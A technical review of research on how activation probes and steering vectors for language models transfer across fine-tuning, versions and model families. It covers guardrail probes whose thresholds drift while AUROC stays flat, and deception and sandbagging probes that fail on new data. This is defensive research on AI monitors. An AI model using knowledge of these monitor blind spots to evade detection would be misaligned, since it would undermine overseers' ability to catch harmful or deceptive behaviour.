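The amount of accuracy that probes lose after fine-tuning varies between studies. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals, their ordinary probes lost 0.051 to 0.097 AUROC on XSTest, averaged over layers. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, probes for harmful prompts lost a median of only about 0.009. They do not know whether the model, the data, the task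 or the amount of training accounts for the difference.

More training does not seem to damage detectors more. The distilled models were trained on 800,000 examples, far more than in a typical LoRA run, yet their probes degraded less. In Shire and Kim's experiment, the threshold errors were larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. The content of the training examples may matter more than their number.

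Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the base model, while Duan included every one of six fixed layers where the original probe was reasonably good. This difference could favour Tsatsos's results, but the effect looks small. When Tsatsos tried every layer with a simpler classifier using only the safety direction, the worst average loss was 0.030.

Tsatsos also reports averages over eight groups of prompts, which can hide a large loss in one group, while Duan counts big drops. When the probe using a single fixed layer was moved to the distilled Llama model in Tsatsos, it lost 0.019 on average but 0.125 on prompts about historical events. A loss of that size would show up in Duan's count.

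The evidence about ranking is more consistent when probes move from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. Shire and Kim tested this with probes for harmful prompts in six pairs of models from five families, including Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, which Tsatsos did not test. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Mitra reported partial transfer in the opposite direction, from instruction-tuned models to their base models, but those figures are no longer valid because of the errors in the evaluation code.

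### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Fine-tuning can shift many activations in the same direction. If every activation h becomes h + s, every score changes by w·s, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make the old threshold useless. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of harmless prompts, so 1% of them score above it. If all scores rise by one standard deviation, 9% of harmless prompts will score above it. If the average stays the same but the scores spread out by 20%, 2.6% will.

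Shire and Kim measured this effect on 16 public updates. They trained probes for harmful prompts and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts on the old model. They then used the same probes and thresholds on the updated model. The table shows seven of their 18 tests.

| Update | Change in the false-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
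| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | × 2.2 | 41% to 54% | 0.917 to 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of post-training | × 1.06 | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |

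In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17 is higher than the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.) Recall nearly doubled because the threshold had become much more permissive, not because the probe had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second Mistral update had the opposite effect, and the detector missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts, up from a quarter.

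A check based on AUROC would have missed all of this, because AUROC changed by at most 0.006 across all 18 tests. No probe would have counted as damaged under Duan's criteria. Measuring the similarity between the two models' activations would not have revealed the problem either. Linear CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

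The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, which all started from base models. In the second group, mostly updates to instruction-tuned models, it doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The second group also used chat formatting and different prompts, so Shire and Kim do not conclude that thresholds are safer once a model has been instruction-tuned. They cite an anonymous submission, *The Base Case* (2026), which reports smaller threshold changes after updates to already post-trained models. It tested OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, where the rankings also held but the thresholds shifted.

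#### A small component of a long shift

Shifts in the average and spread of the scores on harmless inputs account for most of the change in the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the new average and standard deviation, the resulting change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of 63 tests. When they adjusted only the average, this was true in 73%.

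Shire and Kim's LoRA runs show that an update can move a probe's average score even when it shifts the activations almost at right angles to the probe's direction. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, general training had shifted the average harmless activation by a distance of 29 and safety training by 51, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. The cosine between the shift and the probe's direction was −0.001 for general training and 0.041 for safety training, so the components along the probe were about −0.04 and 2. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate was 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times after general training. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they had only one run of each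 kind and do not claim to have demonstrated the cause.

This is compatible with the old directions keeping their meaning after fine-tuning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that an instruction-tuned model still uses its base model's features but activates them in different contexts or with different strength. A probe's direction could then remain useful even though the average and spread of the scores along it change.

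#### Re-setting the threshold

Repairing the threshold is easier than repairing the direction. Someone who has kept 1,000 harmless prompts can run them through the updated model and set the new threshold so that ten of them score above it. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought Shire and Kim's false-positive rates back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Recall can still be lower than before. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, it was 35% after the repair, compared with 40% on the base model. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless prompts used to set the old threshold. *The Base Case* reports that the false-positive rate stays off target when they do not.

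Duan's realignment addresses how well a detector ranks inputs, and it can leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim applied the same kind of repair to 18 public updates and tests and nine LoRA runs. The false-positive rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map and in 13 with a rotation, possibly because a linear map fitted to noisy pairs predicts values close to the average, which narrows the spread of the scores. Even for ranking, realignment may be less reliable than Duan's 111 successes suggest. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, followed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the drop in probe performance appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment recovered much of it, but in some cases the realigned probe did worse than the frozen one.

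Less is known about thresholds after quantization. Duan measured AUROC and recall at fixed false-positive rates, but not how many harmless prompts exceed the old threshold on a quantized model. The small changes in AUROC make a large shift less likely but don't rule it out.

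## Failures that coordinates do not explain

When a detector fails on a new model, a change of coordinates is only one possible cause. The new model may not represent the property, or the threshold may be wrong. The detector may also have learned something narrower than its developers intended, in which case it would fail on new data even with its original model. These faults need different repairs, and four tests can usually distinguish them.

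### Four tests for a failed transfer

1. Train a fresh probe on the target model with labelled examples. If it works, the target represents the property at that layer. If it fails at every layer, even with a nonlinear classifier, the information is probably missing, and no map between the models can restore it.
2. Align the target's activations with the source's using unlabelled texts, as Duan did, and apply the old probe. If the probe works again, the fault was in the coordinates.
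3. Keep the probe and reset its threshold on harmless prompts. If this restores the false-positive rate and the recall, the fault was calibration. If the AUROC has fallen, calibration can't be the whole explanation.
4. Return to the source model and test the original probe there on the kind of data that the target receives. The coordinates are the same as in training, so a failure means that the probe never read the general property.

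Duan's fine-tuned models passed the first two tests, which points to coordinates. Most of Shire and Kim's updates needed only a new threshold.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a detector for cyberattack requests on model A and sets its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The developer then moves the detector to model B and tests it on familiar prompts, which resemble the training data, and on new prompts, in which security professionals ask legitimate questions about topics that attackers also ask about.

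| Detector (invented results) | AUROC on familiar prompts | AUROC on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe on model A | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Original probe on model B, unchanged | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Original probe on model B, after alignment | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Fresh probe on model B, trained on the same kind of prompt | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The fresh probe scores 0.94, so model B represents the property. Alignment without labels raises the old probe's score from 0.52 to 0.90 on familiar prompts, so the difference in coordinates explains most of the loss there. At the old threshold, the aligned probe flags 6% of harmless prompts and 60% of attacks. Resetting the threshold lowers false positives to 1%, but the probe then catches only 30% of attacks, compared with 50% on model A at the same false-positive rate. The new threshold therefore fixes the false alarms, but the probe still separates attacks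 from harmless prompts less well than it did on model A.

On new prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on model A and 0.68 on model B after alignment, so alignment recovered nearly all of the probe's original performance. The remaining problem is the training data. A developer who had tested the probe only on model B, with new prompts and no alignment, would have found an AUROC of 0.51 and might have blamed the coordinates for the whole failure.

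### Detectors that fail on their own model

Real detectors often fail the fourth test. An informal replication of work on deception probes used five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, covering roleplay, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 AUROC on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.468 across 30 tests on a different dataset. In all five models, probes trained on roleplay usually scored sandbagging answers as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. A flipped axis in a new model could produce the same reversal, but each of these probes was tested on the same model it was trained on.

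*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports similar failures in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The three datasets contained false answers given on instruction, deceptive roleplay, and statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Probes scored at least 0.98 on the dataset they were trained on and between 0.147 and 0.874 on the others. In the two larger models, Kumar also retrained each probe at the layer that worked best for the other dataset. This did not improve the average score, which suggests that mismatched layers were not the main cause. But this control experiment gives higher averages than the main results even at the original layers, where the two should agree, so its exact figures are doubtful.

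Classifiers of truthful answers have the same problem. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that linear classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common. When training pushed most weights to zero, the classifiers used almost entirely different coordinates of the same model's activations. Mixtures of probes and tasks did not solve the problem, probably because activations from different tasks form clearly separated clusters.

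Detectors tested on the RAGTruth benchmark could have learned to recognize the type of task instead of hallucinations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* examined this benchmark, which combines question answering, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. About 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers to the data-to-text task contained hallucinations, compared with about half for the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. SEP and SAPLMA, two of the detectors that Deng and colleagues moved between model families, scored 0.71 and 0.70, and the leading detector, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

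RAGTruth's data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe could identify those prompts perfectly from the model's activations. A detector can therefore do well on RAGTruth by recognizing the prompt's format. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a separate question-answering dataset.

### Harmful requests and legitimate requests on the same topic

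In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject, such as using malware and analysing it in an authorized investigation. He trained a probe on each of five models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test of harmful and harmless requests, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs that each matched a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form.

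At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 on Llama-3.1-8B). At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so a standard test of false alarms would not have revealed the problem.

Resetting the threshold did not fix the problem. Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, and the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate ones flagged) was still 23% to 33%. But when he trained new classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models, their AUROCs on held-out pairs were 0.980 to 0.995. The coordinates were the same throughout. So the models did represent the difference between harmful and legitimate requests, but the original training data had led the probes to a direction that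 did not capture it well.

Within a pair, the old probes scored the harmful request higher than the legitimate one 83% to 93% of the time. But across pairs, a legitimate request on one topic could easily score higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold worked well.

The failure also occurs without activations. Classifiers that used only the words or letter sequences in the requests scored at least 0.976 on the broad test but at most 0.567 on the pairs. After training on matched pairs, they reached about 0.95, and adding activations to the text features gave no clear improvement.

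### Better subspaces and more varied training data

A probe that fails on new data may have learned a poor direction when a better one was available. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find better directions without using examples from the new dataset. They trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations from roleplay, using the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most. Probes trained on each new dataset with these same components scored 0.869 to 0.950, so the components contained enough information to detect deception in the new data.

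An ordinary probe trained on roleplay scored 0.706 on reports of insider trading. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and asked it to rate how well the contrast between them would generalize. A probe trained on the 19 components with the best ratings scored 0.881. Using labels from the new dataset to choose the components, while still fitting the probe's weights on roleplay, raised the score to 0.929. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily did not transfer better than the others, which suggests that it relied on details specific to the roleplay data.

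The method helped less with sandbagging, raising the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662, compared with 0.832 when target labels guided the choice. The informal replication also moved a roleplay probe to sandbagging data on Llama-3.1-8B, but it used an earlier layer and got 0.157, far below the 0.606 starting value. The layer, or some other detail of the fitting, can therefore determine whether this transfer is weak or strongly reversed.

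More varied training data can also help. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to tell the truth or lie in eight writing styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. Probes trained on plain text averaged 0.485 across these styles in the 27B model. Probes whose training data included four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four in the 27B model and 0.979 in the 4B model.

Varied data helped less than it appears from these figures. In the second experiment, probes trained only on plain text already scored 0.921 in the 27B model and 0.916 in the 4B model on the four held-out styles, so the extra styles added about 0.06. Kumar used a different layer of the 27B model in this experiment, which may explain much of the rest of that model's improvement.

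The improved probes may not detect lies either. Between 29% and 41% of the answers that Kumar labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the model answered correctly despite instructions to lie. In the two models that Kumar checked, a probe trained on plain text recognized these answers as reliably as real lies. The probe probably detected the instruction to deceive rather than lying itself, though that might still be useful to a monitor.

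Schwarz provides further evidence that broader training helps. He fitted directions on 3,008 labelled requests from 43 categories, correcting for how much the activations vary in each direction. These directions scored 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs, which were not used for training. However, he also changed the layer, the prompt format and the way he combined tokens, so the training data may not fully explain the scores.

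### A signal that some models lose

In these experiments, retraining usually showed that the information was still in the model. The strongest case of a modest architectural difference removing information comes from Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. He studied "decision quality", by which he means whether a model's prediction of the next token is worse than its confidence would suggest. The measure works as follows:

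1. For each token, compute the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A high loss means a bad prediction.
2. Record the model's confidence, which is the probability of its top choice, and the length of the activation at the chosen layer. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from these two numbers, and label each token by whether its loss was higher than predicted.
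3. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activation.
4. Convert all the quantities to ranks. Remove from the ranks of the loss and of the probe's score whatever the ranks of confidence and length can predict linearly, and correlate what remains.

Carmichael calls the resulting correlation observability. A value of 0 means that the probe adds no information beyond confidence and length, and he treats values up to 0.15 as the detection floor. Controlling for confidence and length reduced the correlation between the probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289 in the smallest GPT-2 model, and by an average of 60% across 14 models. A stricter version of the measure also removes what a small neural network can predict about the loss from the model's final layer.

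The Pythia language models share a tokenizer, a type of optimizer and a source of training text, but differ in size and shape. Observability was about 0.10 in all three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.208 and 0.382 in the other six models. The table shows seven of the nine.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Observability | With final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
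| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from the training text | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

No layer of the 410M or 1.4B model did much better, and nonlinear probes reached only 0.139 and 0.172. Some of the signal remained, because on the 1.4B model the probe trained on real labels still beat every probe trained on shuffled labels.

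The 1.4B model also had the signal early in training, with an observability of 0.297 after 256 steps, close to the 1B model's 0.315. Both fell below 0.15 around step 16,000, but only the 1B model made a lasting recovery. The 1.4B model still became better at predicting text, so a failure in training does not explain why it lost the signal.

The 1B and 1.4B models both have a width of 2,048, so a probe for decision quality trained on the 1B model could run unchanged on the 1.4B model, but it would probably fail. Correcting for a mismatch in coordinates could not restore most of the signal, because even a new probe trained on the 1.4B model detects little of it.

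#### The limits of the Pythia result

Carmichael could not determine which part of the architecture matters, because 24 layers and 16 heads always occur together in the Pythia models. The combination isn't harmful in every model, since GPT-2 Medium also has it and all four GPT-2 sizes scored between 0.29 and 0.30. The training recipe must matter as well, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width, depth and number of heads but scored 0.313 and 0.093.

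A model that loses its signal for decision quality does not necessarily lose others. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.093 for decision quality, but Tsatsos's probe for unsafe prompts worked well on it. Carmichael did not test whether models also lose signals for deception, refusal or harmful requests.

The practical loss may also be modest. Carmichael counted a prediction as an error if its loss was above the median, and had the probe and the confidence measure each flag 20% of tokens. Errors that only the probe flagged made up 14.5% of all errors on Mistral-7B and 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. By the same measure, a random score would catch 13.0% of errors on the smallest GPT-2 model.

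### Several directions for one concept

A low cosine between two models' probes does not by itself show that their coordinates differ, because two good probes for the same concept can have a low cosine even within one model. Suppose two coordinates both record whether a prompt is harmful, each with its own random noise. If the average harmful and harmless prompts are 4 standard deviations apart on each coordinate, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an AUROC of 0.998, although their cosine is 0.

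Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found something close to this in four small instruction-tuned models. One direction was fitted to the largest value of each coordinate across the request's tokens, and the other to the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt. At the same layer, the two directions were on average about 73° apart (cosine 0.29). Each had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of activation it was fitted to and at least 0.90 on the other kind.

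The fitting rule can also matter. Across 12 models, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations was only 9° from a direction optimized for AUROC. A rule that scored prompts by their angle to a direction, instead of by a dot product, produced a direction about 73° away, but its average AUROC was still 0.962.

Not every direction works, however. When Llorente-Saguer removed the mean-difference direction from the first kind of activation in the instruction-tuned models and fitted a new probe to what remained, the average AUROC fell to 0.598. For a given way of reading the activations, the signal was therefore fairly concentrated in one direction.

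An angle of 73° can also come from a real change in the model. In Gemma-3-1B, the harm directions of the base and instruction-tuned versions were 73° apart, even though both were fitted at the same layer with the same rule. On the instruction-tuned model, the base model's probe had an AUROC of 0.922, while a fresh probe scored 0.979. At a 1% false-positive rate, the base model's probe caught 18% of harmful prompts and the fresh one caught 75%. Two equally good probes on one model could also be 73° apart, so the angle alone does not show whether the model changed.

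Cosine similarities between probes from different models, such as those Mitra reported, are therefore weaker evidence about coordinates than they seem, especially if the probes used different tokens or fitting rules. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found dissimilar classifiers across tasks, but different weights alone would not show that the classifiers detect different things. The classifiers' failure to transfer between tasks is much better evidence that they do.

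## Fitting a map between two activation spaces

If two models differ mainly in their coordinates, converting one model's coordinates into the other's should make an old probe work again. Duan's realignment did this for updated versions of the same model. The method also applies to unrelated models, where a frozen probe usually scores near chance.

### Ridge regression and Procrustes rotations

As in Duan's repair, the experimenter runs the same unlabelled texts through both models, here the source model A and the target model B, and records a pair of activations (h_A, h_B) for every text. The next step is to find a matrix M and an offset c for which

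h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Ridge regression chooses the M and c that minimize

Σ ‖h_A − M h_B − c‖² + α‖M‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over all texts. The second is α times the sum of the squared entries of M, which discourages large entries. Without this penalty, a matrix with millions of entries could fit chance patterns in the sample. The experimenter tries several values of α and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error on texts left out of the fit. M does not have to be square, so the two models may have different widths.

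The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations. It subtracts each model's average activation, adds up the products h_A h_Bᵀ over all texts, and factors the resulting matrix as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S only stretches along the axes. Leaving out the stretch gives Q = U Vᵀ, the rotation that brings B's activations closest to A's. If the models' widths differ, Q matches the smaller space to a subspace of the larger one. Comparing the two methods shows how much of the difference between two models comes from using different axes.

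### Different rules for probes and steering vectors

A probe on model A computes w·h_A + b. Replacing h_A with its prediction from h_B gives

w·(M h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

This is an ordinary linear probe on model B, with weights Mᵀw and offset w·c + b. Multiplying the weights of a probe trained on A by the transpose of M, the matrix in the map from B to A, therefore gives the weights for B.

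A steering vector v follows a different rule, because it is a change in an activation. Let N and e be the matrix and offset of a map from A to B, so that h_B ≈ N h_A + e. If h_A changes to h_A + v, the prediction for h_B changes by

N(h_A + v) + e − (N h_A + e) = N v

The offset cancels, and the steering vector moves by the forward map.

Suppose model B stores A's two coordinates in reverse order and doubles the one that came first in A. The activation (3, 1) in A becomes (1, 6) in B. The map N from A to B has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the reverse map M has the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

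- The probe w = (1, 1) becomes Mᵀw = (1, 0.5). It scores (3, 1) as 4 in A, and (1, 6) as 1 + 3 = 4 in B.
- The steering vector v = (1, 1) becomes N v = (1, 2). In A it changes (3, 1) to (4, 2). In B it changes (1, 6) to (2, 8), which is how B stores (4, 2).

Moving the probe by the steering rule would give (1, 2), which scores the activation in B as 13. This wrong probe can also change how activations rank. In A, (0, 5) scores 5, higher than (3, 1). The same activation is (5, 0) in B, where the wrong probe scores it as 5, lower than the 13 it gives the B version of (3, 1).

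For a rotation, the reverse map is the transpose of the forward map, so both rules give the same vector. The rules differ only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

### Matching tokens and layers

When two models use different tokenizers, their activations may be impossible to pair token by token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, recorded activations only at the last token of each text, where both models have processed the whole text. They used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut in half, for 12,800 pairs. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, so their activations can be paired at every token.

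Sadeghi and Becker used the layer at the same relative depth, about 0.44, in every model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fixed a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer whose activations correlated most strongly with that layer's. The search needs only a small sample of text and no labels.

Fitting the map takes little computation. If both models have a width of 4,096, M has 16.8 million entries. But each row is a separate regression with 4,096 weights, so 12,800 pairs provide about three examples per weight. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on CPUs.

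Training a new probe is often simpler than fitting a map. If the labels describe the prompts, such as whether a prompt asks for malware, a developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and train a probe on the resulting activations. A map is more useful when the labelled data are lost or confidential, or when there are many probes to move.

### Probes moved between three model families

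Sadeghi and Becker tested maps in both directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained truthfulness probes on true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment probes on restaurant and shop reviews. The probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on the models they were trained on. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps only on Wikipedia text, so the maps contained no information about either concept.

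The table shows each transferred direction's result as a share of the target model's own result. For probes, the result is the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. For steering vectors, it is the change in the model's answers or word choices, with side effects on unrelated text held equal.

| Concept | Probe, ridge map | Probe, rotation | Steering vector, ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 80–93% | 44–69% |
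| Sentiment | 86–91% | 57–95% | 65–93% |

At 81% to 91%, a transferred probe would score between 0.87 and 0.92 on a target model whose own probe scores 0.96. The frozen detectors that Deng and colleagues moved between model families scored about 0.5, although on a different task. Most of what these probes detect is therefore present in all three models, and a linear map can convert it from one model to another.

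A rotation did about as well as the general linear map in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes moved to Gemma. Murphy and Brostow found that rotations could transfer directions for single words, and this result extends the finding to truthfulness, which no single word captures.

The maps predicted the activations poorly, explaining 48% to 70% of the variance on new Wikipedia text but only 13% to 26% on the truthfulness texts. A probe can still work because it uses only one direction. If activations varied equally along 100 directions and a map recovered 20 of them perfectly and the rest not at all, the map would explain 20% of the variance, but a probe on one of those 20 would be as accurate as before the mapping.

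#### Losses that AUROC hides

AUROC understates the loss here too. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the target probe's separation, d′. Under the same normal model as before, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches 56% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe with 65% to 79% of that separation would catch 24% to 36%.

That calculation assumes the threshold was chosen on the new model. The offset w·c + b puts the scores back on the old scale, so in principle the old threshold still applies. But general linear maps left the false-positive rate well off target in all 27 of Shire and Kim's cases, even though they mapped between versions of the same model.

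#### Steering vectors transferred less well

Sadeghi and Becker steered with the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For truthfulness, this vector affects behaviour more than the best probe direction, while for sentiment the two work about equally well. In 11 of the 12 cases, the transferred vector kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe kept of its AUROC. These shares measure different things, and when they used d′ instead of AUROC for the probes, the count fell to 9 of 12.

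Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance that a share of at least 0.8 would count as strong transfer and one below 0.5 as weak. By these criteria, one case showed strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for steering, two showed strong transfer for both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between the two limits. All 12 cases also involve the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects several cases. They therefore describe the advantage of probes as a tendency and note that part of the steering loss may come from imperfect maps.

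The choice of rule mattered. Probes moved to Gemma by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their AUROC above chance. Gemma's steering vectors had almost no effect, or a slightly reversed one, when moved to the other models by the probe rule, but they had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors when moved by the steering rule.

### Models within one family

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between the activations of smaller and larger models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it. They then replaced the larger model's activations at one layer with activations mapped from the smaller model and ran the larger model's remaining layers.

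| Smaller to larger model | Smaller model's own loss | Larger model's own loss | Loss with translated activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

A lower loss means better predictions of the next token. On GPT-2, the combined model did as well as the smaller model alone. This is about the best one could expect, since the smaller model supplied all the information. On Pythia and Gemma, the combined model did worse than either model, so the maps lost something the later layers needed.

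Probes transferred well even on Pythia. When probes trained on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks were applied to Pythia-160M activations mapped into the smaller model's activation space, their average accuracy was similar to that of probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. Steering vectors transferred less predictably. Vectors that make Gemma-2-2B answer in another language worked nearly as well on Gemma-2-9B as the larger model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between.

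Lee and colleagues fitted a map without running either model on any text. They took the output vectors that two models use to score the same 100,000 tokens, which requires a shared vocabulary, and found the linear map between them by least squares. They then used this map to transfer steering vectors from the middle layers of one model to the other. Within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, the transferred vectors mostly had effects similar to those of the target model's own steering vectors, on behaviours such as refusal, sycophancy and toxic language. The GPT-2 result is again more informative, because the Llama models are related through pruning.

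Sadeghi and Becker also list *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) among the papers that used affine maps or autoencoders to move steering vectors between models. The test of a transferred vector in such papers is how the target model behaves. A success shows that the models share some structure, but it doesn't measure how well a detector would transfer.

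### One adapter per model and a shared detector

The maps so far convert one model's activations into another's. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, instead convert every model's activations into a common space and train one detector there. Their system, ACT-ViT, looks for wrong answers in three steps:

1. Collect the activations from all layers and all tokens of an answer, and reduce them to a grid of 8 layers by 100 tokens by keeping the largest values in each region.
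2. Multiply every activation in the grid by a matrix that belongs to the model, called its adapter. All the adapters produce vectors of the same length.
3. Pass the result to a transformer that processes the grid like an image and estimates whether the answer is correct. All models share this detector.

The team trained the adapters and the shared detector together on labelled answers. To add a new model, they froze the shared detector and trained only a new adapter. They tested this on five datasets with Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving each model out of the original training in turn. The shared detector with the new adapter beat the best ordinary probe in 13 of 15 cases, and its AUROC was 0.021 higher on average across all 15.

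Much of that advantage comes from the detector's design, since it uses many layers and tokens while the probes use one layer and one token. A fairer comparison is with the same kind of detector trained from scratch on the new model. The frozen detector with a new adapter scored higher in 9 of 15 cases, but its average lead was only 0.003 AUROC. So with a new adapter, a detector trained on two models worked about as well on a third as one trained on that model from scratch.

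This is weaker evidence for shared structure than it may appear, because the adapter is trained on labels. A matrix with this many entries could learn to detect the signal on its own and map it to whatever activations the frozen detector responds to. Comparing the result with that of an untrained frozen detector would distinguish between the two explanations.

ACT-ViT also needs labelled answers from the new model. In a test on one question-answering dataset, it needed only 1,000 labelled answers from Mistral-7B to beat a probe trained on 10,000. But its adapter for Mistral had already been trained on other datasets, so it may need more labelled answers for an entirely new model.

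### Weak transfer between small models

An informal study of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters found much less transfer between families. It fitted linear maps on 10,000 general texts and used them to transfer probes for three tasks. The table gives accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a news story is about sport | 97% | 71% |
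| Whether a text is toxic | 74% | 64% |
| Whether a film review is positive | about 75% at best | about 50% |

On the sport task, the probe trained directly on Llama-3.2-3B scored 98.6%, so transfer within the family barely lowered the score. Transfer from Gemma to Qwen was mostly better than chance but too weak for a usable detector.

The contrast is limited evidence about model families in general, because the two Llama models are related through pruning and the study tested only one pair from different families. On the sport task, a map between families gave 50% when fitted on the news stories themselves and 71% when fitted on general text. More relevant text should help, so part of the problem may lie in how the maps were fitted.

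The study also measured accuracy, which falls if a map shifts the scores past the threshold, even if their order stays the same. Its figures may therefore understate how well the probes transferred.

### Translated activations that did not help the receiving model

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested whether one model could use another's activations while answering questions. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, which share a tokenizer. With all activations scaled to the same length, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with Pythia-410M's own.

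They then gave both models 396 questions that require combining several facts and inserted translated activations from the smaller model into the larger model about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

| Activation used at that layer | Answers that contained the correct one |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 8.8% |
| The model's own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the translated one | 4.9% |
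| The translated one, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
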